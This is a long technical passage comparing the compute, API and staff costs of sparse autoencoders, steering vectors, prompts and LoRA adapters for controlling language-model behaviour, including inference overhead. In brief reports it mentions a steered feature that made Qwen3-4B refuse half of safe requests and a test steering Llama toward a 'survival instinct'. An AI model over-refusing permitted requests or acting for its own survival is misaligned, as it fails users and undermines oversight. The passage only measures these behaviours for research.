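Training a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the reference model takes about 60 hours on an H100 and costs about $180, some 45,000 times as much as computing a difference of means. Few developers need to pay this, because they can download a dictionary someone else has trained. They still have to find a feature that produces the behaviour they want, and a careful search can offset most of the savings from needing fewer examples.

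### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into one number for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild *x* from the few features that remain active:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *b* and *c* are trained offsets, and σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and the developer can use that direction as a steering vector.

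Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models with this loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and few of them would correspond to a recognizable concept. The right λ is hard to guess, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs for each layer, each with a different λ.

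The SAE learns from activations, so the language model first has to process the training text up to the chosen layer. For a model of width *n*, a dictionary of *M* features has about 2*nM* weights. With *T* training tokens, *P* parameters up to the chosen layer, and the usual 2 operations per parameter for running a model and 6 for training one, the total is:

operations = *T* × (2*P* + 12*nM*)

The formula slightly overcounts, because training doesn't need to pass gradients back from the encoder to the language model, but it still fits a published measurement. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 features in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, which they reported as 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. If the model was Gemma 2 9B, with a width of 3,584, the formula gives 23 trillion operations, which over 45 milliseconds is about 52% of the peak.

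For layer 15 of the reference model, *P* is about 3.75 billion and *n* is 4,096. The table uses the token counts Lieberum and colleagues chose for each dictionary size and the same H100 speed and price as before.

| Dictionary for the reference model | Training tokens | Operations per token, model + dictionary | Total, in quadrillions | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, layer 15 | 4 billion | 7.5 + 0.8 billion | 33,000 | 23 hours | $69 |
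| 65,536 features, layer 15 | 8 billion | 7.5 + 3.2 billion | 86,000 | 60 hours | $179 |
| 1 million features, layer 15 | 16 billion | 7.5 + 51.5 billion | 945,000 | 656 hours | $1,968 |
| 65,536 features, each of 32 layers | 8 billion | 16 + 103 billion | 953,000 | 662 hours | $1,985 |

For small dictionaries, most of the compute goes into running the language model. These estimates are low, partly because Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, which is slower on an H100 than the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here.

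Measured times also vary widely. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports that training a dictionary on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B took 116 A100 GPU-hours, while training one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a slightly smaller model, took 352 with the same 80 GB of text. The difference probably comes from the software or hardware setup. Even at the H100 price of $3 an hour, the two dictionaries would cost about $350 and $1,060.

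### Storing or streaming the activations

One option is to save all the activations to disk before training. 8 billion activations from one layer of the reference model take up 131 TB at 4 bytes per number. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They also wanted to keep the activations so they could retrain dictionaries at will while they experimented.

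This calculation may not hold for someone who rents storage. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 131 TB for ten days costs about $870, while rerunning the reference model up to layer 15 costs $125. Reading the data fast enough is also difficult, since a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB per second.

The alternative is to stream activations from the language model straight to the SAE and then discard them. Several SAEs can share one stream. Training five with different values of λ would take 131 H100 hours and cost about $390, compared with $895 for five separate runs.

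### Labelling the features

Training produces numbered features without names. According to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the usual way to label a feature is to collect the texts in which it is most active, show them to a stronger language model, and ask for a short description of what they share. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also tested their labels by giving a model a label and a shuffled set of texts and asking it to pick out those in which the feature was active.

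If each label takes 2,000 input tokens of example texts and 50 output tokens, labelling 65,536 features costs about $440 at the API prices used earlier for contrastive pairs. That is more than twice the cost of training the dictionary, and testing the labels would roughly double the labelling cost. A developer could use a cheaper model, or skip labelling if they only plan to search by activation.

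### Dictionaries available for download

Gemma Scope's main release in 2024 had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. They covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at over 20% of what was used to train GPT-3, while Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of what was used to train Gemma 2 9B. At 6 operations per parameter per token, both come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations, which would take about 45,000 H100 hours and cost about $135,000.

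Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters to build it. McDougall and colleagues don't report the number of training tokens or the total compute. For the instruction-tuned models, they saved work by starting from the base models' dictionaries and training them further on the tuned models' answers.

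In 2026, the Qwen Team released 544 dictionaries covering every layer of seven Qwen models, without stating how much compute was used to train them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, but doesn't give the training time. It also mentions Llama Scope, an earlier release that covers every layer of the reference model.

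A dictionary trained on a base model often works on its instruction-tuned version too. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with dictionary reconstructions, and the base model's dictionaries damaged its predictions only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the tuned model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same for Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked text step by step, except at the deepest layer. A developer can therefore try a base model's dictionary before training a new one.

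### Finding a feature that controls the behaviour

A developer can search the feature labels for words related to the behaviour without collecting examples or generating answers. However, a label describes the texts in which a feature is active, and strengthening the feature may have a different effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studies this mismatch.

To search by activation, the developer runs positive and negative examples through the model and the encoder, then picks the features whose average activation differs most. The encoder adds about 3% to the reference model's arithmetic. A single example can be enough to find candidates. He et al. took one request for help with hacking and looked for features that were often and strongly active in the refusal that followed.

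On Qwen3-4B, strengthening the feature that He and colleagues chose raised refusals of unsafe requests in one test from 68.5% to 95.0%, while strengthening a random feature lowered them to 2.3%. The chosen feature also raised refusals of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%. The researchers wanted the model to refuse everything, but someone who wanted it to refuse only harmful requests would have to search for another feature.

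The most direct way to search is to measure each feature's effect on the model's answers. Generating ten answers for each of the 65,536 features would take a few dollars of GPU time under the same assumptions, but judging all 655,360 answers at the earlier API prices would cost about $1,670. It makes more sense to shortlist features by label or activation first. Testing twenty candidates at five strengths, with ten answers per combination, requires 1,000 answers, which cost about $2.55 to judge.

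*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* combined both kinds of search on a laptop. It generated 2,000 answers with Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,000 with each of two other models, to rank the features. Generating the answers was by far the slowest step, taking about nine hours for Llama's 2,000. Ranking the features took about 15 minutes per layer, and a further test of different strengths used about 600 answers and took half an hour.

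Published compute figures for a search can leave out a lot of work. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports 1.5 GPU-hours for tests on a Llama dictionary, including a complete repeat on another machine. This figure excludes abandoned searches, failed runs and finding the groups of features to test.

### How many behaviours must share a dictionary

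A new dictionary pays for itself only if finding a feature costs less than building a difference of means. The number of behaviours needed to break even is:

cost of the dictionary / (cost of a difference of means − cost of finding a feature)

The table applies this to the 65,536-feature dictionary for layer 15. The first two rows count only compute. The last two also include $440 for labels, which brings the dictionary's total cost to about $620, and $3.42 for the 200 generated pairs used to compute each difference of means.

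| Costs included | How the developer finds a feature | Behaviours to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | By label | About 45,000 |
| Compute | By activation on the same 200 pairs | Never |
| Compute, labels and examples | By label, without comparing candidates | About 180 |
| Compute, labels and examples | By label, then testing 20 candidates | About 620 |

Searching the dictionary by activation on the same pairs can never recover its cost, because the developer can already compute a difference of means from those activations. The dictionary can recover its cost only if it saves the developer from preparing examples. In the last row, testing 20 features costs $2.42 more than testing a single vector at the same strengths, which leaves a saving of only $1 per behaviour. If the steered model writes its own examples, preparing them costs only about $1, which is less than the extra testing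 costs.

A shorter training run lowers the threshold. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on only 50 million tokens. On the reference model, this would cost about $1.12 and break even on compute after about 280 behaviours. The same experiments first used 500 million tokens to work out how to rescale the activations, and including that step raises the threshold to about 2,000 behaviours. Labelling would cost as much as before, so it would make up nearly all of the total cost.

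A developer who downloads a dictionary needs compute only to search it for a feature. The reference dictionary takes up about 1.1 GB at 2 bytes per number, but once the developer has chosen a feature, only its 8 KB column is needed. Ostermann and colleagues rate dictionary-based steering as inefficient in both data and compute, and difference-based steering as efficient in both. Their rating is fair for a developer who has to train the dictionary, but one who finds a good feature by its label needs almost no compute and less data than a difference of means requires.

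Using less compute may result in weaker control. On AxBench, Jin and colleagues list scores of 0.151 for SAE features and 0.178 for difference of means on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.191 and 0.322 respectively on Gemma 2 9B.

Training a dictionary is easier to justify when it has uses besides steering. A difference of means requires the developer to name a behaviour in advance, whereas a dictionary can help explain a fault that nobody expected. In a Qwen Team example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the features by their activation on that answer revealed one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. The Qwen Team also used its dictionaries to classify toxic text and to find benchmarks that test the same abilities.

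*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used dictionaries only for this kind of analysis. It trained SAEs on single GPUs for two models, including the instruction-tuned version of the reference model, and used them to interpret the paper's steering vectors. All the steering used ordinary vectors.

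## The cost of tuning, testing and rebuilding a control

A thorough search for a steering vector's best layer and strength can cost over 4,000 times as much as extracting the vector, but for the reference model the search still costs only about $19. Staff time costs more, because someone has to check the answers before the first release and again after every change of base model.

### Searching for a layer and a strength

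A vector that works at one layer may do little at another, and setting the strength too high makes the text incoherent. The simplest search tries every combination of layer and strength. Testing ten layers and eight strengths on 100 prompts produces 8,000 answers, or 1.6 million generated tokens at 200 tokens each. Extraction requires reading only about 120,000 tokens, and one pass over the pairs gives a vector for every layer.

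A judge model then scores the 8,000 answers, which costs $18 with the earlier API prices, 500-token rubric and 10-token verdicts. Assuming an H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second in batches, it produces the answers in 13 minutes for $0.67. Code that handles one request at a time would take 25 hours at the 57 milliseconds per token that Jin and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 9B on an A100.

The winning combination also needs a test on fresh prompts. Suppose all 80 combinations have a true success rate of 80%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and the highest of 80 independent results would be about 90%. Using the same prompts for every combination reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

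#### Testing fewer layers

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) cut the search from 110 combinations to 15 by steering only at the three layers where Braun's ratio was highest. This ratio is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread within each side. They computed it at each layer from activations they already had.

They tested five behaviours on three models, including the reference model. On multiple-choice questions, testing the three layers gave a median of 97% of the full search's improvement. For free-text answers, the median was 100% when they built the vector from the average activation over the whole answer, and 90% when they used only the answer's last token. Testing only one layer lowered the free-text medians to 89% and 33%, respectively.

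Some failures don't show up in the medians. When Hundia and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a survival instinct, the three shortlisted layers gave a score of 0.50 out of 1, while the full search found one that scored 0.76. If the shortlisted layers perform poorly, it makes sense to try more layers before giving up on the vector.

Hundia and colleagues also scored fluency and kept only combinations for which more than 28 of 32 answers were at least somewhat fluent. Without this check, a judge can score gibberish as the target behaviour, such as hallucination. Scoring fluency separately doubles the amount of judging.

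#### Default layers and coarse searches

Other researchers skip the layer search. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method on both their models. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the layer just past the middle. A short search later confirmed that choice on Qwen2.5-1.5B but selected layer 10 on Llama 3.2 3B.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a coarse-to-fine search over steering strengths and layers. The search first tests strengths 1 to 5 at two default layers, with five questions per combination, then tests strengths in steps of 0.1 around the best one. It excludes combinations with an average coherence below 75 out of 100, and stops early if an eligible combination scores well enough.

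| Search | Combinations | Prompts each | Answers | Cost of one judge call per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, 8 strengths | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | $18.00 |
| 3 layers with the highest ratio, 8 strengths | 24 | 100 | 2,400 | $5.40 |
| 1 default layer, 8 strengths | 8 | 100 | 800 | $1.80 |
| 2 default layers, coarse then fine strengths | Up to 20 | 5 | 100 | $0.23 |

The last row assumes five questions in the fine stage too, which is too few to compare strengths 0.1 apart. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of five has a standard error of about 9 points. The coarse stage can find a usable range with five questions, but the fine stage needs many more.

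### Searching for a prompt

Judging one draft of a prompt on 100 requests costs about 23 cents, so judging ten drafts costs $2.25. Writing the ten drafts takes two and a half hours at fifteen minutes each.

An automatic prompt optimizer replaces some of this work. It runs the current prompt on examples, shows the failures to a language model, and keeps the model's rewrite if it scores better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* that existing optimizers are designed for hundreds to thousands of calls to the model. When they capped GEPA, a popular optimizer, at 250 calls, it returned the original prompt unchanged in 86% of runs.

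The paper's own optimizer, BudgetAPO, first makes 16 calls to measure how much scores vary between examples. It then tests each rewrite on about (σ/0.10)² examples, with a minimum of 10, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and 0.10 is the target standard error. A noisy task with σ = 0.48 needs 23 examples. With two rewrites per round, a budget of 250 calls allows 11 rounds at 10 examples per rewrite, but only 4 at 25.

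Across seven benchmarks and five models, BudgetAPO raised the average score from 59.0 to 63.5, while the best competing optimizer reached 61.5. Every optimizer started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which left plenty of room for improvement, so a carefully written prompt may gain less. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), GEPA did not improve a prompt for competition mathematics that already scored close to the maximum.

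With the reference prompt and question, making and judging 250 calls costs about $2.30 at the same API prices, and 5,000 calls cost $46. The optimizer's own calls are extra. Agents cost more to optimize because they take many steps per task. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) estimates that GEPA costs $15 to $156 per benchmark, and in most cases nearly all of that is the cost of running the agent.

### Searching for adapter settings

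The main settings for a LoRA adapter are the learning rate, the rank and the number of passes over the data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) tried nine learning rates at each of nine ranks, for 81 combinations. Training the reference adapter 81 times would cost about $8 on a rented H100, or $53 on Tinker. Judging 100 answers from each adapter would add $18.

Most of this grid is unnecessary for a small dataset. Baseten found that even low ranks have enough capacity, so a developer can fix the rank at 16 and try five learning rates for about 50 cents. Saving the adapter after each pass lets the developer check whether fewer passes would have been enough. If the developer later changes the rank, they may need to search again, because the best learning rate on mathematics data fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512.

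Trying variants of LoRA is a lower priority. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared them at eight learning rates. With each method at its best rate, the best variant beat plain LoRA by only 0.08 points. Many variants looked better at low rates, where plain LoRA was undertrained.

### Tests before release

Every control needs the same tests, whichever method produced it. The sizes below are a reasonable minimum for one behaviour, again with 200-token answers.

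| Test | Size | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should show the behaviour | 200 | $0.45 |
| Requests that should not show it | 200 | $0.45 |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | 200 | $0.45 |
| Fluency of those 600 answers | 600 | $1.35 |
| Unrelated tasks with known answers | 500 | None |
| Long conversations with a simulated user | 50 conversations of 20 turns | $20.33 |
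| Total | | $23.03 |

Long conversations account for most of the cost because the model that plays the user has to process the conversation again before each message. Writing the user's messages in advance would cut the total to about $4, but then they couldn't depend on the answers. The unrelated tasks should cover the abilities the product depends on. Yang and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and instruction following, as well as social bias and truthfulness. To limit the cost, they ran the more expensive tests on only 50 of their 500 concepts.

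The judge also makes mistakes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human grades for a customer-support product. On the company's own test questions, the best metric accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. A developer should therefore read a sample of the answers, which takes about two hours for two hundred.

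### Typical failures

Prompts are sensitive to phrasing, so the tests should include paraphrased requests. Ostermann and colleagues associate full fine-tuning with forgetting and unintended changes in behaviour, which tests on unrelated tasks can reveal. The side effects of steering usually grow with its strength, so any increase in strength needs new tests.

Steering can also fail on inputs unlike those used to build the vector. Yang and colleagues built their controls with English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The losses below are relative to the unmodified Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 2.

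| Control | Overall gain kept in the other languages | Relevance lost: English, other languages | Fluency lost: English, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 100% | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| LoRA | 92% | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68% | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Difference of means | 46% | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The difference of means brought the concept into answers about as strongly in the other languages as in English. Its overall gain fell because the answers became less relevant and less fluent. A test that checked only for the concept would have missed this decline.

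### When the base model changes

When a host shuts down a model, its fine-tuned versions shut down too, so customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose access to it on 14 January 2027. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers can't fine-tune it through the self-serve platform, which stops accepting jobs on 6 January. They will have to use a prompt or move to another host.

OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for previews. For GPT-4.1, it gave only three months' notice, on 14 October 2026. Casey and colleagues report having to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. A developer who runs open weights can keep the old model for as long as it is good enough.

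#### Steering vectors

A vector trained on one version of a model sometimes works on another. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. In the other direction, the figure was 28%. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version's results worse.

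Moving a vector between separately trained models requires a conversion. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that an unconverted vector can have the opposite effect, although its experiments used very small models. One way to convert a vector is to run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other. *VERS* (2026) used such maps to move a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to others with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction shortened the reasoning of all of them, but its strength had to be set separately for each model.

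A map between two models of width 4,096 requires fitting 16.8 million numbers, whereas extracting a new difference of means takes a few seconds. Converting an existing direction therefore makes sense only when finding it took a lot of resources, as in *VERS*, which relied on a network that explains activations in words.

#### Adapters

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put an old adapter on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained further on other texts. The adapter performed worse than it did on the original model, but better than using no adapter. Their method, ReLoRA, starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the changes to the base model, then trains that mix further. It reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

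*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the weight changes that turned the Llama 3.0 base model into its instruction-tuned version and added them to the Llama 3.1 base model, without further training. The resulting model often performed about as well as the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

Both approaches require the old and new models to have matrices of the same shape, which may not be true of a new generation. Retraining a single adapter takes so little compute that keeping the training examples is more useful than having a way to transfer the weights. Transfer matters more to a company with many adapters. Xu and colleagues give the example of 2,000 adapters that each take four A100 hours to retrain, or 8,000 GPU-hours per update.

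#### Prompts

A prompt can be moved to a new model unchanged, but the new model may follow it differently. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search product built on GPT-4-32k. Its old prompts passed 97.3% of the tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Rewriting them with more explicit instructions brought GPT-4.1 to 100%. The first migration took a couple of months. A later one, done after the company had built a set of 110 test questions, took a couple of weeks.

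Rewriting a prompt for a new model isn't always worthwhile. Casey and colleagues moved a prompt from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and found that it worked well unchanged. Neither manual changes nor two automatic optimizers clearly improved it.

A higher average score can hide new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with version 3.5 under the same prompt. Accuracy rose, but the new model failed on 5.7% of the cases the old one had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal, such as the model's confidence, that reliably identifies such cases. The developer has to save the old model's answers and compare them with the new model's case by case.

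### Maintenance for a year

The estimate below assumes two base-model changes a year, more than retirements alone usually require. Each change takes six hours of staff time, two for reading answers and four for fixing prompts, code or data, at an assumed $100 an hour. The model runs on a rented H100.

| Control | Work after each change | API and GPU cost per change | Yearly cost with staff time |
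|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Five new drafts and the release tests | $24 | $1,250 |
| Steering vector | 200 new pairs, a three-layer search with fluency scores, and the release tests | $37 | $1,270 |
| LoRA adapter | Training at five learning rates and the release tests | $25 | $1,250 |

The methods' costs differ by less than the cost of one hour of staff time, so the method that needs the least manual repair is the cheapest to maintain. Six hours may be far too little for a complex product. If each migration took one person two weeks (80 hours), two migrations a year would cost about $16,000 with any of the three methods.

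## What each method adds to the computation of a request

The reference system prompt more than doubles the GPU time of a request if the server processes the prompt again each time. If the server keeps the prompt's KV cache and reads it once per batch of requests, the increase is under 2%. The calculated increases for steering vectors and LoRA adapters are even smaller. In practice, steering can still slow a model noticeably, especially when a method decides at every token whether or how strongly to steer.

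### Added operations and memory

Without its system prompt, the reference request has a 300-token question and a 300-token answer. Prefilling the question takes 4.8 trillion operations (300 tokens × 16 billion operations per token). The 1,000-token system prompt adds 16 trillion operations at the same rate.

Attention adds a little more. For each earlier token, comparing queries with keys and weighting values both take one multiplication and one addition for every number in the 32 heads, at every layer:

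2 steps × 2 operations × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 32 layers = 524,288 operations

The system prompt adds 16.4 trillion operations to prefill, including attention within the prompt and from the question back to it. During decode, each answer token attends to 1,000 more tokens, which adds 0.52 billion operations, or about 3% of the 16 billion it needs without the system prompt.

A steering vector adds far less computation. The software can multiply the vector by its strength in advance, so steering one layer takes 4,096 additions per token. Steering all 32 layers takes 131,072, which is under a thousandth of a percent of the model's computation per token.

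An unmerged LoRA adapter computes *Ax* and then multiplies the result by *B*. Each of the 41.9 million parameters in the rank-16 adapter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which adds 83.9 million operations. Merging the adapter into the model's weights removes this extra computation.

| Control | Added to prefill | Added per answer token | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|
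| 1,000-token system prompt | 16.4 trillion operations (340%) | 524 million (3%) | 131 MB for each request, unless requests share it |
| Steering vector, one layer | 1.2 million (0.00003%) | 4,096 (0.00003%) | 8.2 KB for all requests together |
| Unmerged rank-16 adapter | 25 billion (0.5%) | 83.9 million (0.5%) | 83.9 MB for all requests together |
| Merged adapter | None | None | None |

### Why operation counts mislead during decode

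At each decode step, the GPU has to read all 16.1 GB of the model's weights from memory. This takes 4.8 milliseconds at an H100's rated memory speed of about 3.35 TB per second. The 16 billion operations would take only 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. For a single request, the delay a control adds therefore depends on how many more bytes the GPU has to read, so a control that adds 3% to the arithmetic doesn't add 3% to the delay.

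The GPU can use the same read of the weights for every request in a batch, but it also has to read each request's own KV cache, so the time it spends reading caches grows with the batch size.

For one request, the system prompt's 131 MB cache adds 0.8% to the memory read at each step. With 123 requests in a batch, reading a separate copy of the cache for each one takes as long as reading the weights.

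#### A batch of 64 requests

Suppose 64 reference requests are all halfway through their answers. The system prompt increases each request's context from 450 to 1,450 tokens and its cache from 59 MB to 190 MB. The table shows how much the GPU reads at each decode step and how long that takes at its rated memory speed.

| Control | Weights and adapter | KV caches | Total | Time per step | Increase |
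|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 GB | 3.8 GB | 19.8 GB | 5.9 ms | |
| Steering vector | 16.1 GB | 3.8 GB | 19.8 GB | 5.9 ms | Under 0.001% |
| Unmerged adapter | 16.1 GB | 3.8 GB | 19.9 GB | 5.9 ms | 0.4% |
| System prompt, read once for the batch | 16.1 GB | 3.9 GB | 20.0 GB | 6.0 ms | 0.7% |
| System prompt, read for each request | 16.1 GB | 12.2 GB | 28.2 GB | 8.4 ms | 42% |

The last two rows involve the same arithmetic but use different attention kernels, the GPU programs that carry out the attention step. An ordinary kernel handles each request separately and reads that request's whole cache. A kernel that supports shared prefixes reads the system prompt's keys and values once and compares them with the queries of all 64 requests together, then handles each request's own question and answer separately.

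To combine the two parts, the kernel has to keep the total attention weight of each. Let *s*₁ be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores over the shared prefix, and *o*₁ the resulting weighted average of its values. Let *s*₂ and *o*₂ be the same quantities for the request's own tokens. The attention output is then:

*o* = (*s*₁*o*₁ + *s*₂*o*₂) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

Apart from rounding, this equals the result of attending to all the tokens at once, so sharing the reads doesn't change the answer.

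Even when the prompt's cache is stored only once, an ordinary kernel may still read it again for every request. Some of these repeated reads may not have to go to main memory, because each layer's part of the prompt's cache takes up 4.1 MB and fits into the H100's 50 MB of fast on-chip cache. The actual figure may therefore fall between those in the last two rows.

Storing the system prompt once saves space. An 80 GB GPU has 64 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 810 requests of 600 tokens each if they share one copy of the system prompt, but only about 300 if each request needs its own. Both figures ignore the engine's working memory.

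#### GPU time for a whole request

Adding a request's prefill time to a sixty-fourth of its batch's decode time gives a single figure for the request. Prefill of the question takes 12 milliseconds on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. The request's share of 299 decode steps is 27.7 milliseconds, which brings the total to about 40 milliseconds.

| Control | GPU time per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|
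| None | 39.7 ms | |
| Steering vector | 39.7 ms | Under 0.001% |
| Unmerged adapter | 39.8 ms | 0.5% |
| System prompt, cached and read once for the batch | 40.2 ms | 1.5% |
| System prompt, cached but read for each request | 51.8 ms | 30% |
| System prompt, processed afresh and read for each request | 92.4 ms | 133% |

Prefill accounts for most of the time the prompt adds, so caching saves more time than a better attention kernel. With both, the prompt adds only about half a millisecond more than a steering vector does. These figures are idealized, because real software rarely reaches the rated memory speed and adds its own delays.

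### Do long contexts make prompts negligible?

In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu argues that steering's low overhead is a weak selling point because prompts add little overhead too. A prompt of 50 to 400 tokens is a small part of a long context. He concludes that it adds less than 0.06% to compute or KV cache once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens, and less than 0.01% at 16,000.

These percentages are far too low. Every token uses the same amount of KV cache, so the prompt's share is its length divided by the context length. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 400-token prompt takes up 9.8% of the cache, whatever the model's dimensions. The post correctly gives about 2.5% for a 100-token prompt, which contradicts its conclusion.

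Wu's compute figures are also too low. Like his memory formula, his formula for the added operations assumes a single head of dimension 64, which gives 192 operations per earlier token per layer instead of the 16,384 the reference model needs. The formula also omits the feed-forward matrices from the model's ordinary computation and gives 67 million operations per layer instead of 436 million.

The two errors partly cancel, because counting a single head understates the prompt's relative compute and leaving out the matrices overstates it. For 400 tokens in a 4,096-token context, the formula gives 0.11%, about a tenth of the correct value for the reference model. The post's table lists 0.24% for the same case, which matches neither the formula nor the correct value.

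| Steering prompt | Total context | Share of KV cache | Extra arithmetic per answer token | Wu's figure for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 400 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 9.8% | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 50 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 0.3% | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 400 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.06% |

The calculation also leaves out prefill. Processing 400 tokens takes the reference model 6.4 trillion operations, unless the server has cached them. If most of a 4,096-token context is prompt, those operations are again about a tenth of the prefill.

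Much of Wu's argument still holds after the correction. A 50-token instruction takes up little of a 4,096-token context by any measure, and its share falls as the context grows. Replacing it with a vector would save very little, and the vector would need its own file and extra code. The argument is weaker for long prompts. A 1,000-token prompt takes up 62.5% of the KV cache in the reference request, and its share falls below 5% only when the context exceeds 20,000 tokens.

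The 400 tokens take up 52 MB and require 6.4 trillion operations in a context of any length. Their share is smaller in a long context only because the rest of the request takes more memory and computation.

### A short question with a longer steering prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, follow Wu's advice to state the context size, but their example is much shorter. They calculate how much computation a 100-token steering prompt adds when it precedes a 20-token question with a 128-token answer. The model is Llama 2 7B, which has the same width and number of layers as the reference model.

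They put the prompt's prefill overhead at 83.57% and its decode overhead at 0.41%. (Their formula gives 83.37% for prefill, so the published figure probably contains a typo.) The prefill figure is the steering prompt's share of the operations for all 120 tokens, whereas the decode figure is an increase over the unsteered model. The prefill overhead is about 500% when it is also expressed as an increase, because the prompt makes the input six times as long.

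All the overheads in the table are increases. Bao and colleagues consider both adding a vector and clamping, which sets the activation's component along the vector to a fixed value.

| Control on Llama 2 7B | Increase in prefill | Increase per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token steering prompt | About 500% | 0.41% |
| Vector added to every token | 0.000032% | 0.000032% |
| Clamping on every token | 0.00013% | 0.00013% |
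| Vector added to four prompt tokens | 0.0000064% | None |
| Clamping on four prompt tokens | 0.000025% | None |

The steering prompt adds about 68% to the arithmetic of the whole request. With a 16,000-token input instead of the 20-token question, the prompt would add only 0.77% to the prefill arithmetic, so Bao and colleagues agree with Wu about long contexts. Their example with the 20-token question is more relevant to a chatbot that answers one-line questions, while Wu's is more relevant to an assistant that reads long documents.

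The four-token vector is Bao and colleagues' own method, PrOSV. It steers a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none in the answer. The answer still changes because its tokens attend to the keys and values computed from the steered tokens. They report that this takes 37 times less computation than steering all 148 tokens. The ratio is correct, but the saving is only about 590,000 operations in a request that takes 1.9 trillion.

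The better reason to steer fewer tokens is that it reduces accuracy less. Gemma 2 9B answered 93.0% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly without steering. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% with a steering prompt, 68.4% with PrOSV, which steers fewer tokens, and 8.6% with a trained vector on every token. A developer who chose either vector method over the prompt to save compute would therefore lose some accuracy.

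### Methods that decide at each step

Adaptive steering methods adjust the steering strength as the model generates text, so that they intervene only where it helps. This requires extra computation at every token. For example, FLAS slowed a 9-billion-parameter model's decoding by 39% in Jin and colleagues' test.

#### DIRECTER

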